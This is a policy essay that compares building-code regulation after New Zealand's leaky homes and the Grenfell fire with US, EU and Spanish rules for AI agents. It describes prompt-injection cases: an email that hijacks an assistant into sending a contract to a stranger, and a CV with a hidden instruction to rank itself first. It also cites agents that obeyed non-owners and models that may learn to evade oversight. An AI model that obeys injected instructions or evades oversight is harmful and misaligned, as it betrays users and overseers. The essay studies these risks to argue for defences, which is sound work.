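An architecture rule for AI agents could include a similar clause. It might require developers to separate the part of an agent that reads untrusted content from the part that acts, but allow any other design that protects users equally well. Twin Agent, which performs well in tests but has no formal guarantee, would be an obvious candidate for this exception. The regulator would then have to decide which tests could prove it equivalent.

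### New Zealand's leaking homes

A 1986 review of New Zealand's building rules found them inefficient and costly to follow. Parliament passed the Building Act in 1991, and a performance-based code came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the code was meant to improve the economy by encouraging innovation and efficiency in building.

The political scientist Peter May examined the results in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004). The Act created a national Building Industry Authority to work out the details, but left most of the regulation to local councils. Builders could have a private certifier approve their work instead of the council, and the council had to accept the certificate. The Act did not specify any inspections during construction.

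In the mid-1990s, new homes began to rot. Many had a fashionable Mediterranean look, with flat roofs, almost no eaves, and seamless cladding that resembled stucco. Water got in around windows and roof joints, and where builders had left no gap behind the cladding, the water could not drain or dry out. A 1995 change to the timber standard had also allowed builders to use untreated pine, which decays quickly when wet. Mosley (2025) reports in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* that builders themselves thought proper drainage and flashings, the strips that keep water out of joints, would have added little to the cost.

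In a 2009 estimate for the government, PricewaterhouseCoopers put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 buildings. Mosley also cites an estimate of $23 billion for 89,000 buildings. Both come to roughly $260,000 to $270,000 per building, so they differ mainly in how many buildings they count as leaky. Some defects took decades to come to light. In 2024, inspections of a 61-unit complex in Auckland, built around 2000 and approved by private inspectors, found widespread faults. One unit had sold for $850,000, and the next sale was at about $420,000. The owners could not sue because the ten-year legal limit had passed.

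May traces the failure to a loose rule combined with weak checking. The code gave little detail about keeping out moisture, and no approved method existed for making a building weathertight. Neither councils nor private certifiers could judge how the new cladding would perform. The Authority had not properly vetted the certifiers, many of whom were poorly trained. Some councils were lenient with builders to attract development. Developers could choose where to build and who would approve the work, which led to what May calls "a race to the bottom". *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* adds that information about problems travelled slowly from local authorities to the people overseeing the system.

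Performance rules themselves may not have been to blame. British Columbia had its own wave of leaking condominiums in the 1980s and 1990s under a largely prescriptive code. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) notes that many people see New Zealand as a textbook example of how not to implement performance-based regulation, which is a criticism of the execution. Two official investigations reached a similar view and did not recommend a return to prescriptive rules.

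The government proposed tighter rules in 2003, which it said would add about 3% to the cost of a new house (Good Returns, *Govt announces building law changes*, 2003). *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the system that replaced the old one in 2004 as "still performance-based but more conservative".

### Guidance and the Grenfell Tower fire

England made a similar change in 1985, when it replaced the 306-page building regulations of 1976 with 25 pages. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry explains that the government removed all the technical requirements from the law and left broad statements of what a building must achieve. Most of the old detail moved into official guidance called Approved Documents. Builders did not have to follow the guidance, and following it did not guarantee that they had met the law.

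Grenfell Tower was a concrete block of flats in west London. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, contractors covered it in insulation and thin aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the panels and up the outside of the building, killing 72 people.

The regulations required a building's outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". In its first report, in 2019, the Inquiry found that the refurbished walls did not. The performance rule therefore already prohibited the cladding, but the people responsible for the work did not apply it properly.

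The guidance offered two ways to comply on a tall building. Builders could check the wall piece by piece, using insulation that would hardly burn and an outer surface that met a standard called Class 0. Or they could have a laboratory set fire to a full-scale model of the whole wall and measure how far the flames spread. Most of the witnesses involved in the design either thought the team had used the piece-by-piece route or did not know which it had used.

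Class 0 described only how a surface behaved in small tests, so an aluminium skin could meet it whatever was inside the panel. Lawyers for some of the bereaved and survivors argued that the core counted as "filler", which the guidance restricted along with insulation. The Inquiry disagreed, because in that context "filler" meant material for plugging gaps. Neither prescriptive rule therefore covered the core, the most dangerous part of the wall. The guidance did cover the insulation, which failed to comply with it.

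The guidance also advised that most residents could stay in their flats during a fire, because concrete floors and walls would contain it. That advice stopped being safe once builders began wrapping towers in a continuous layer of combustible material, but nobody updated the guidance to warn designers.

In 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended that the government replace Class 0 with the full-scale test. In a large test in 2001, panels with the same kind of core burned violently, but the department did not publish the result. The Inquiry concluded that officials were well aware of the risks by 2016, but Class 0 stayed in the guidance until after the fire.

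Manufacturers made matters worse by misrepresenting the fire safety of their products. The Inquiry found that Arconic, which made the panels, had deliberately hidden how dangerous they were when folded into the shape used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had put fire-resisting boards at critical points in a test wall so that it would pass, and the test laboratory's report did not mention them. Kingspan, whose insulation was also on the tower, had claimed that one successful test showed its product was suitable for any tall building, although a full-scale test applies only to the exact wall tested.

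The Inquiry also found that many construction professionals treated the guidance as the law. It considered this inevitable when the guidance reads like instructions, because many professionals lacked the skill to turn a broad requirement into a choice of materials. So although England's law set a performance standard, much of the industry worked to an outdated prescriptive one.

### The 2018 ban on combustible cladding

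The UK government responded with a prescriptive rule. Its *Building (Amendment) Regulations 2018* guidance explains that builders may use only materials in European fire classes A1 and A2-s1, d0, which burn very little or not at all. The rule covers the outer walls of flats, hospitals, care homes and student housing at least 18 metres tall, both in new buildings and in building work on existing ones. The government later extended it to hotels, hostels and boarding houses, according to its *Review of the ban on combustible materials*.

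The Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Building (Amendment) Regulations 2018* (2018) says the ban "will leave no room for doubt" about which materials are suitable. Builders of these towers could no longer choose between the two routes in the guidance or rely on a "desktop study", in which an expert uses tests of other walls to predict how a wall would perform. The ministry estimated the direct cost to businesses, charities and public bodies at £24.9 million to £33.7 million a year. Of the 460 responses to its consultation, 69% supported the ban.

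Even this rule needs a list of exemptions, because some parts of a wall, such as seals and window frames, have no practical substitute. The ministry planned to review the ban every year and expected changes in technology to affect the list. The ban also still relies on laboratory tests to classify materials.

### The case for requiring results

So many countries moved away from prescriptive codes because of their drawbacks. Before 1938, a manufacturer in London with a new fire-resisting product had to lobby for a place on an approved list and then wait for the next revision of the law. That year the city's rules began to refer to a national test standard, and any product that passed could be used immediately. The Inquiry calls this an important step for the construction industry.

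May's review of earlier research found that performance rules reliably give firms more flexibility and may make compliance cheaper. Inspectors may also interpret a broad rule inconsistently, and large firms may be better able than small ones to develop alternatives. May presents these two effects as hypotheses and says they depend on how a government designs and enforces its rules.

The strongest argument against prescribing methods is that prescriptions can stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. A broad duty to resist the spread of fire covered plastic-cored panels, even though its drafters may never have seen one, while Class 0 did not cover them. The 2018 ban could have the opposite problem, since it largely rules out structural timber in the outer walls of these buildings, even if a future design proves safe in a fire.

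But New Zealand shows that someone still has to work out what a broad duty means for each new material, and builders under pressure to cut costs are badly placed to do so. The Inquiry recommended keeping the functional requirements but revising the guidance at least once a year. It also recommended drafting the guidance cautiously enough that anyone who followed it could be confident of meeting the law.

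### What each form needs from inspectors and tests

A prescriptive rule needs inspectors who can recognise the prescribed parts and who visit before other work covers them. It also needs an expert body that notices when builders start using something the drafters hadn't considered, because otherwise a wall can pass every check and still be dangerous.

A performance rule needs tests that resemble real conditions, laboratories that don't depend on the manufacturer's goodwill, and inspectors who understand what a result covers. A full-scale fire test measures a whole wall rather than its separate parts, so a builder who swaps the insulation can't rely on the old result. Similarly, an AI agent's test score applies only to the combination of model, tools and permissions that was tested, and the developer may change any of these within weeks.

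Codes that prescribe methods and codes that require results both need inspectors who lose nothing by refusing approval. New Zealand's private certifiers competed for business from the people they were checking. A regulator of AI agents that let developers pick their own assessors would risk the same conflict of interest.

### Judging building codes

Both kinds of code are feasible. Builders have followed prescriptive rules for centuries, and the cladding ban was practical because mineral wool, brick and solid metal panels were already on the market. Skilled firms can follow performance codes, but many ordinary builders need detailed guidance as well. A regulator of AI agents might therefore impose a legal duty to prevent harm, approve an architecture for developers who want certainty, and add an equivalence clause for those with better ideas.

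Prescriptive rules are easier to check, because finding out whether a panel belongs to class A1 is far easier for an inspector than predicting how a wall will burn. But an easily checked rule is of little use if it measures the wrong thing, as Class 0 did.

Building regulators have an advantage over agent regulators on robustness, because building materials and fires do not adapt to defeat a rule. A barrier that lasts 30 minutes in a fair test should last about as long in any wall where the builder installs it correctly. People do adapt, as the manufacturers and developers showed, but better enforcement can reduce fraud and shopping for lenient inspectors.

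Attackers study an agent's defences and, as Ma and colleagues showed, can get past a filter that stops every fixed attack. If a regulator used a fixed test to accept an alternative architecture as equivalent, the approval could become worthless as soon as attackers adjusted. The test would have to include skilled people or programs trying to break the design, and the regulator would have to repeat it as attacks improved.

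## US federal software procurement and supplier attestations

A government can also set rules for software as a customer, by refusing to buy products that don't meet its conditions. The Pentagon's Ada policy worked this way. In the 2020s the US government tried a broader policy, under which federal agencies could use a company's software only after the company signed a statement that it followed certain security practices when developing it.

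### How a buyer makes rules

A president would not need a new law to require particular architectures for the AI agents that federal agencies buy. Existing statutes let the president set purchasing policy and let the White House budget office (OMB) set security policy for civilian agencies. An executive order or OMB memo binds the agencies, which pass the requirement on to companies that want to sell to them. But in 2022 a federal appeals court found that purchasing law probably didn't allow a president to require covid-19 vaccination for contractors' staff. A rule about the software an agency is buying is more closely tied to the purchase and would be easier to defend.

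Suppliers often apply a federal procurement rule to the products they sell to all their customers, because maintaining a second version would cost more than compliance. If a company secures the computers on which it builds its software, every customer benefits. But large cloud companies already run separate services for the US government, so a supplier can limit a requirement to a government edition when that edition is worth maintaining. A developer who built privilege separation into an email assistant might sell that version to everyone, or sell it only to agencies and offer other customers a more capable one.

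Private buyers may also copy federal terms. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) advises companies to borrow the structure of a new federal AI clause for their own contracts, but warns that they lack the government's bargaining power.

### From SolarWinds to a signed form

In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had broken into the systems SolarWinds used to build its network management software and had hidden malicious code in an update. SolarWinds then sent the update to thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain* describes the May 2021 order as a direct response to such incidents.

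Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), directed NIST to identify practices that would make software suppliers more secure. The order's list began with "administratively separate build environments", a design standard for the supplier's development systems rather than for the product.

NIST responded with the Secure Software Development Framework, whose current version dates from February 2022. It groups practices under preparing the organisation, protecting the code, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Developers choose their own tools and methods, so the framework as a whole is closer to a management-based rule.

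OMB made part of it compulsory in September 2022. Its memo M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producer before using software developed or substantially changed after that date. A second memo, M-23-16, postponed the deadlines in June 2023 and exempted free, publicly available products such as web browsers. In March 2024 CISA released a common form so that a supplier could give every agency the same statement. Agencies had to collect the form by June for critical software and by September for all other software.

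The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign that the company:

- built the software in secure environments, which it kept separate from one another, monitored, and protected with multi-factor authentication
- made a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy
- recorded where its own code and outside components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible"
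- checked for vulnerabilities with automated tools or a comparable process, and gave outsiders a way to report them

None of this governed the structure of the product. A company could truthfully sign the attestation for a program written entirely in C. It could also sign for an email assistant that reads strangers' messages, opens any contract and writes to any address, since the developer intended each of those features.

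### Who checked the signatures

Suppliers uploaded the form to a CISA website or sent it to the agency, and usually had to do nothing more. An agency could ask for supporting documents. A supplier could also submit an assessment by an approved outside firm instead of its own signature, but self-attestation was the normal minimum under M-22-18. If a supplier couldn't vouch for one of the practices, it could explain how it was limiting the risk and submit a plan to fix the problem, and the agency could ask OMB for more time.

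President Biden ordered stronger checks on supplier attestations in January 2025, days before leaving office. Executive Order 14144 called for contract language requiring suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations and supporting evidence. CISA would check that every form was complete and test a sample against the evidence. The national cyber director would publish the results, naming the companies, and could refer attestations that failed to the attorney general.

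President Trump removed these provisions in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306, before any supplier had gone through the new checks, but kept a plan for NIST to update its framework. The January order would also have added the attestation to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government contracts. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry took the removal of that provision as a sign that the new administration disliked the form.

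### The False Claims Act

There was no routine inspection, so the system relied on companies' fear of being caught lying. The form warned that a wilfully false statement could be a crime. The larger financial threat came from the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against cheating the government. A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment, causes someone else to submit one, or makes a false statement that matters to such a claim. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. The company can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and a whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf can keep up to 30% of the proceeds.

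The Justice Department began using the False Claims Act more actively against false security promises in 2021. In July 2025 it announced that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle one such case without admitting liability. The department alleged that Illumina had sold agencies machines with software vulnerabilities while falsely claiming that the software met cybersecurity standards. The department considered the claims false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. A former Illumina manager had brought the case and received $1.9 million.

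The Illumina case didn't depend on the common form, but it shows how a false attestation might come to light. Employees know how their company builds its products, and the law allows them to be paid for speaking up. Still, it would often have been hard to prove that an attestation on the form was false, because a company can argue about what counts as a good-faith effort. There is less to argue about in a statement that the part of an assistant that reads mail can't send it, because that is either true or false for a given version of a product. An architecture rule may therefore be easier to enforce this way than the practices in the form were.

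The falsehood must also have mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government keeps paying despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation didn't matter. An agency would therefore weaken its case if it kept buying after learning that some attestations were wrong.

### Why OMB withdrew the requirement

On 23 January 2026, OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded both memos by issuing M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Vought (2026) called the old system "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also wrote that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their needs and that it neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still inventory their software and hardware and set their own policies for judging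 them. They may keep using the form, and they may write contracts that let them request a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components.

There was little public evidence for or against the claim that the form was burdensome and unproven. Vought's memo doesn't estimate what the form cost suppliers or give data on whether their products became safer. Lipner replied in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* on behalf of SAFECode, an industry group he directs. He isn't a reflexive defender of government security schemes, since he also judged that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He wrote that SAFECode hadn't found the attestation especially burdensome, and that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's framework anyway. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the framework's practices.

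Lipner's point also suggests a limit to what the form could achieve. Like the Secure by Design pledge, it asked little of companies that already had good practices. Companies without them were the most likely to sign without doing the work, and nobody was checking whether they had done it.

Other critics worried about incentives. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* relays the reasoning behind a CISA guide for government buyers, which is that suppliers will build in just enough security to make the sale unless customers demand more. The objection about hardware is a reason to add hardware rules, but it doesn't explain why OMB dropped the software rules. Vought's case for tailoring is better, since a payroll system and a public website carry different risks. But suppliers that once signed a single form may now face different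 demands from each agency, which could increase paperwork for those that sell to many agencies.

### What federal buyers ask of AI agents

Nine months after OMB dropped the common attestation requirement, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, reintroduced attestations in a contract clause for AI. GSA made the clause mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. The clause covers purchases of chatbots, "agentic" systems and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors must show that they comply, partly through attestations from their subcontractors, and must report a material violation within 72 hours.

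*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the policy's main terms. The government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens safety guardrails or makes the model's output less truthful. Will mentions no term specifying how developers must divide an agent into parts or which tools a part may call.

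The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which went out for comment in March, came closer to dealing with architecture. It would have required contractors to keep government data "logically segregated" from other customers' data, using measures such as access controls, labels and "policy enforcement points". It would also have required an agent to summarise the steps between its input and output, and contractors to give the government a means of human oversight.

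If a federal official used the email assistant from the earlier examples, neither term would stop the stranger from using the delivery notice to steal a contract. Segregation separates one customer's files from another's, but the assistant would still use the same model to read strangers' mail and open the official's files. The summary of steps would help investigators after the theft by listing the stolen contract and the address it was sent to. Only the term on human oversight might prevent the theft, if the agency used it to require approval before the assistant sent anything.

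The March draft met substantial resistance from industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In June, GSA published a revised draft that assured contractors they would not have to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets. That protection would make it harder for an inspector to see which component of an agent holds which permissions.

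Much of the public argument was about politics rather than security. Earlier drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", but GSA removed most of that language from the final version. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

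Cloud services, including agents that run in the cloud, usually also need approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products. FedRAMP has long drawn its requirements from a NIST catalogue of security controls, and outside assessors check whether a service meets them. At the moderate level, the requirements include least privilege, separation of duties and control over where information may flow. The catalogue also contains a control for a reference monitor, the Orange Book's central idea, but NIST's standard sets of controls for low, moderate and high-risk systems all leave it out. The required controls apply to the service as a whole. An assessor could apply least privilege to the separate parts of an agent, but the text was written for human users and ordinary programs and doesn't require this.

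Defence contractors face similar rules for the computers that hold sensitive government information. Since November 2025 the Defense Department has been phasing in a certification scheme, CMMC, that adds outside assessments for many contractors and a yearly signed affirmation of compliance. The scheme covers the contractor's own network, so a company could be certified and still sell the department an agent with no internal separation. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys and to put them into contracts. An individual agency could write an architectural term into its own contract, but none of the general federal terms described here specifies an agent architecture.

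### Judging procurement rules

The attestation was feasible, at least for established companies. A procurement rule on agent architecture would be harder to meet, because it would change the product as well as how a company develops it. Such a rule would best suit agents with a defined job, as is true of strict separation in general.

Checking was the weakest part of the system. The government collected signed attestations but had no regular way to verify them, and it cancelled the only serious plan to check a sample. Still, a buyer is well placed to check an agent's architecture, because it can make access to the configuration a condition of sale, test the version its staff use, and stop paying if the supplier refuses. GSA has claimed the right to test, but under the terms made public so far, it would mostly be testing the model's outputs rather than the agent's architecture.

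The attestation rule's practices were general enough to apply to new kinds of software, so changes in AI capability did not undo it. GSA's clause addresses new models by requiring contractors to report harmful changes. Zava notes that the clause also provides for notice of a new model and access to test it, which would let an agency repeat its security tests before switching.

The attestation rule failed because the executive branch could cancel it as easily as it had created it. OMB ended the requirement 40 months after the first memo and 22 months after the form appeared, with no vote in Congress and no public comment period. GSA's AI clause has a similar weakness because it is a "class deviation", an exception to the agency's usual contract rules that remains in force only until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. The one advantage of this informality is speed, as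 GSA went from a first draft to a binding clause in about seven months.

The risk of repeal can affect how suppliers respond to an architecture rule while it is still in force. Rebuilding an agent around privilege separation takes a lasting investment, unlike signing a form. If suppliers expect the next administration to drop the rule, it would be sensible for many of them to make a minimal government edition and wait. Formal rulemaking would make the rule slower to repeal, and a statute would be slower still. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a proposal in Congress, includes a provision on federal contractors. A procurement rule could still be a good way to try out an architecture on a limited group of products, provided that agencies record what it costs and how many attacks it stops. OMB had no such record when it withdrew the attestation form.

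## European Union law and Spain's Rule of 2 for agents

The European Union regulates AI by statute, so its rules bind every company that sells to customers there, and a new government can't revoke them by memo. The two statutes that matter most for agents are the AI Act of 2024, which concentrates on risky uses of AI, and the Cyber Resilience Act of the same year, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Neither prescribes an architecture. If one becomes compulsory in practice, it will probably be through the technical standards that spell out the statutes' requirements in detail. Spain's data protection authority has published its own version of Meta's Rule of Two.

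### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

Until the 1980s, European product laws often contained long technical specifications. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, they have set out "essential requirements" and left the detail to standards. For example, EU law requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to choke on. A standard supplies the test, which is that no part may fit completely inside a small cylinder.

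A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC, two bodies whose members are the national standards organisations of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI drafts the text, and the national organisations collect comments during a public enquiry. If the Commission accepts the finished text, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex matches the legal requirements to the clauses that cover them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

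Once the standard is published in the Journal, Article 40 of the AI Act requires authorities to presume that a high-risk system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Understanding standardisation AI Act* explains that public authorities must then prove that a system does not conform. England's fire safety guidance gave builders less protection, since they could follow it and still break the law.

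Companies may ignore a harmonised standard, but they must then show by other means that they comply. A standard that called for privilege separation would therefore work much like a prescriptive building code with an equivalence clause. Article 41 also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself under certain conditions, such as when the standards bodies fail to produce a standard. A provider that departs from these specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

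Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements. For most uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

### Why the AI Act names no architecture

The AI Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. It has no separate category for agents. Nannini and colleagues consider this deliberate, because a definition tied to current designs would need constant updates.

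The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk and must meet the full set of requirements. The provider of an agent that summarises meetings mainly has to tell people they are dealing with AI, even if the agent has the same model and kinds of tools as the one that screens applications.

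The manager's email assistant would normally fall into the lighter group. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers only high-risk systems, so it would not apply to the assistant, even though a stranger's email could make it leak the company's contracts. Article 15 would apply if the provider sold the assistant for ranking job applicants. Makers of general-purpose agents can't always predict how customers will use their products. Nannini and colleagues suggest that makers either exclude high-risk uses, by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest rules they can foresee.

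Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be "resilient" against outsiders' attempts to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must address poisoned training data or models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The list does not name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction is plainly an attempt to change what a system does. The Act's explanatory recital on cybersecurity mentions only "suitable measures, such as security controls".

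Article 15 is therefore a broad performance standard, like England's rule that walls must adequately resist the spread of fire. It does not specify how many attacks a resilient system must withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard such terms are to apply to machine learning, and is meant to help the people who write the standards and tests.

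### The argument for permissions outside the model

Nannini and colleagues argue that the provider of a high-risk agent can satisfy Article 15 only by enforcing permissions outside the model. Only the first of the five steps in their argument is law.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. | The text of the AI Act |
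| Outsiders can hijack an agent through the content it reads and misuse its tools. | Security research |
| An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not delete files", does not reliably prevent this. | Security research |
| Software that the model can't override must therefore limit what the agent can do. | Inference |
| The EU's cybersecurity standard for AI must therefore address such limits. | Inference, with reference to unpublished drafts |

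The second and third steps are well supported. Nannini and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents by Shapira and others. The agents had email, long-term memory and the ability to run commands, and they damaged the systems they ran on and obeyed people who were not their owners. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that training a model to ignore hidden instructions does not guarantee that it will ignore them.

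For the fourth step, Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises email. It only needs to read the inbox, so its developer should not connect it to functions that send or delete messages. A hidden instruction to send a message would then fail. The paper also wants software to stop an agent from exceeding the rights of the user who made the request, and to constrain open-ended powers such as running arbitrary code.

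The legal case for this step is weaker than the engineering case. Article 15 requires solutions appropriate to the risks, so a provider might accept that prompts are unreliable and still argue that a trained model, a filter and constant monitoring are enough. *AutoDojo* found that adaptive attacks often got past a filter, which weakens that argument. But the law sets no required level of resistance, so a court would have to decide how much is enough.

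Limiting permissions also doesn't stop some attacks. An agent that replies to email, for example, can't do its job with a read-only connection. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that existing defences don't stop an agent from causing harm with permissions it legitimately holds. They also recommend reducing an agent's privileges when its input is untrustworthy, which is closer to what FIDES and CaMeL do.

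A job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV for the screening agent to rank that CV first. The agent could obey without calling a forbidden tool, since ranking CVs is its job. Article 15 protects a system's outputs as well as its use, so a provider would need more than permission limits to comply.

The fifth step depends on documents that outsiders could not check. Nannini and colleagues worked from drafts of January 2026, most of them confidential, and they explain that they deduced from the Act what the standards "are expected to require". They are less cautious in their table of agent types, where they report that the cybersecurity draft uses an email agent with read-only rights as an example and flags open-ended code execution as a risk. They also place the cybersecurity duty in Article 15(4) instead of Article 15(5), but this error doesn't affect the argument.

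Nannini and colleagues see a second way the law could require a particular architecture in Article 14, which says that people must be able to oversee high-risk systems. Reviewing an agent's work afterwards may be too late if the agent has already made a payment or emailed a stranger. The provider might then need to build in an approval step, and Nannini and colleagues want software outside the model to enforce it, because the model may have learned in training to evade oversight. These requirements are also inferred, since Article 14 requires only oversight that is proportionate to the risk.

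### The cybersecurity standard and the delay

The draft standard prEN 18282 would settle much of this, but it belongs to a set of standards for the AI Act that is running late. According to the Council of the EU, the set was first due in April 2025. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, with delivery projected for the second half of that year.

To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that the most delayed drafts could skip the usual final vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. If the vote were skipped, comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version. The trade union confederation ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the standards bodies also asked for small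 groups of experts to finish the drafts. So even if an outsider pointed out during the enquiry that the cybersecurity standard neglected agents, it might be published without a fix.

The draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for public enquiry in May 2026. In Germany the comment period ran until 15 July. The standards catalogue still lists the draft at the enquiry stage and not as harmonised, so following it does not yet create a presumption of conformity.

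Much of the draft resembles a management-based rule. The provider must work out the system's circumstances, identify its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decide which risks are relevant, choose measures, test them and document everything. The draft groups its measures mainly by the kinds of attack that Article 15 lists. It also defines indirect prompt injection, the attack that the stranger used on the manager's assistant. But the table of contents in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the clause on threats to generative AI takes up less than a page and that none of the headings mentions agents, tools or permissions.

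The headings don't prove Nannini and colleagues wrong, because a short clause can still contain a strict requirement. But two of the draft's general provisions would weaken any such requirement. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify it in its own documentation. The draft also leaves conventional security of the underlying computer systems to other standards, and some providers may argue that access permissions fall under those standards.

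The EU postponed the law's high-risk rules because the standards were delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026, days before those rules were due to apply. It moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that this gives the committee time to publish its standards.

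If a provider has sold even one unit of a given type and model by those dates, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market with no internal separation.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act may affect more agents than Article 15, because it applies to software whether or not the use is high-risk. It covers products that connect to a device or network. If the manager installs the email assistant on a laptop, the Act covers the program and any remote servers that the manufacturer provides to make it work. The Act generally doesn't cover an assistant that customers use only through a web page, because that counts as a service.

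A manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and design it accordingly. The product must have secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and as few openings for attack as practicable. Its design must also limit the damage from a successful attack. The manufacturer must list the software components and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

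The last of the design duties is close to the purpose of privilege separation, but the Act leaves the method to the manufacturer. The Act also prohibits selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A strict regulator might argue that an assistant with the manager's tools and no separation has such a vulnerability when it goes on sale, since developers know that hidden text can hijack it. The manufacturer could reply that susceptibility to injection is a general weakness of language models, not a flaw in its product. If the regulator's view prevailed, the manufacturer would have to separate the assistant's parts, limit its tools or add an approval step.

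Under the dates originally adopted for the Cyber Resilience Act, its main requirements start nine days after the AI Act's rules for listed uses.

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: requirements for listed high-risk uses |
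| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements for products sold from this date |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

If a high-risk agent meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, authorities must also treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The provider of a recruitment agent might therefore rely on the Cyber Resilience Act instead of prEN 18282.

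ETSI, another European standards body, is writing 17 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, each for a particular kind of product. Nannini and colleagues report that it left browsers with built-in AI agents out of the browser standard. The Act classes browsers as "important" products, whose makers can assess their own products only if they follow a suitable standard. The maker of a browser with an agent will therefore probably need an outside assessor, who will have no agreed design to check it against.

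### Spain's rule of 2

Data protection law provides another way to regulate agents, since an agent that handles email almost always handles personal data. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance for organisations that use agents. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* calls the AEPD one of the first data protection authorities to focus on agents. The UK's authority had published a similar analysis earlier, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*.

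The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) presents the "rule of 2" as a simplified minimum that organisations must never fall below. The AEPD credits industry for the rule in footnotes that link to Chromium's version, which it dates to 2021, and to Meta's blog post as one example of how others have adapted it for agents.

The AEPD illustrates the rule with an agent that answers email automatically. The agent receives messages that might contain an attack, has unrestricted access to sensitive information, and can act without asking anyone. The AEPD concludes that an organisation should not allow this configuration. It describes three that an organisation could manage:

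- If the agent reads uncontrolled content and can reach sensitive information, it must not take any automatic action without human supervision.
- If it can reach sensitive information and act automatically, the organisation needs guarantees that the information involved is intact and secure.
- If it reads uncontrolled content and acts automatically, it must not have access to sensitive information or personal data.

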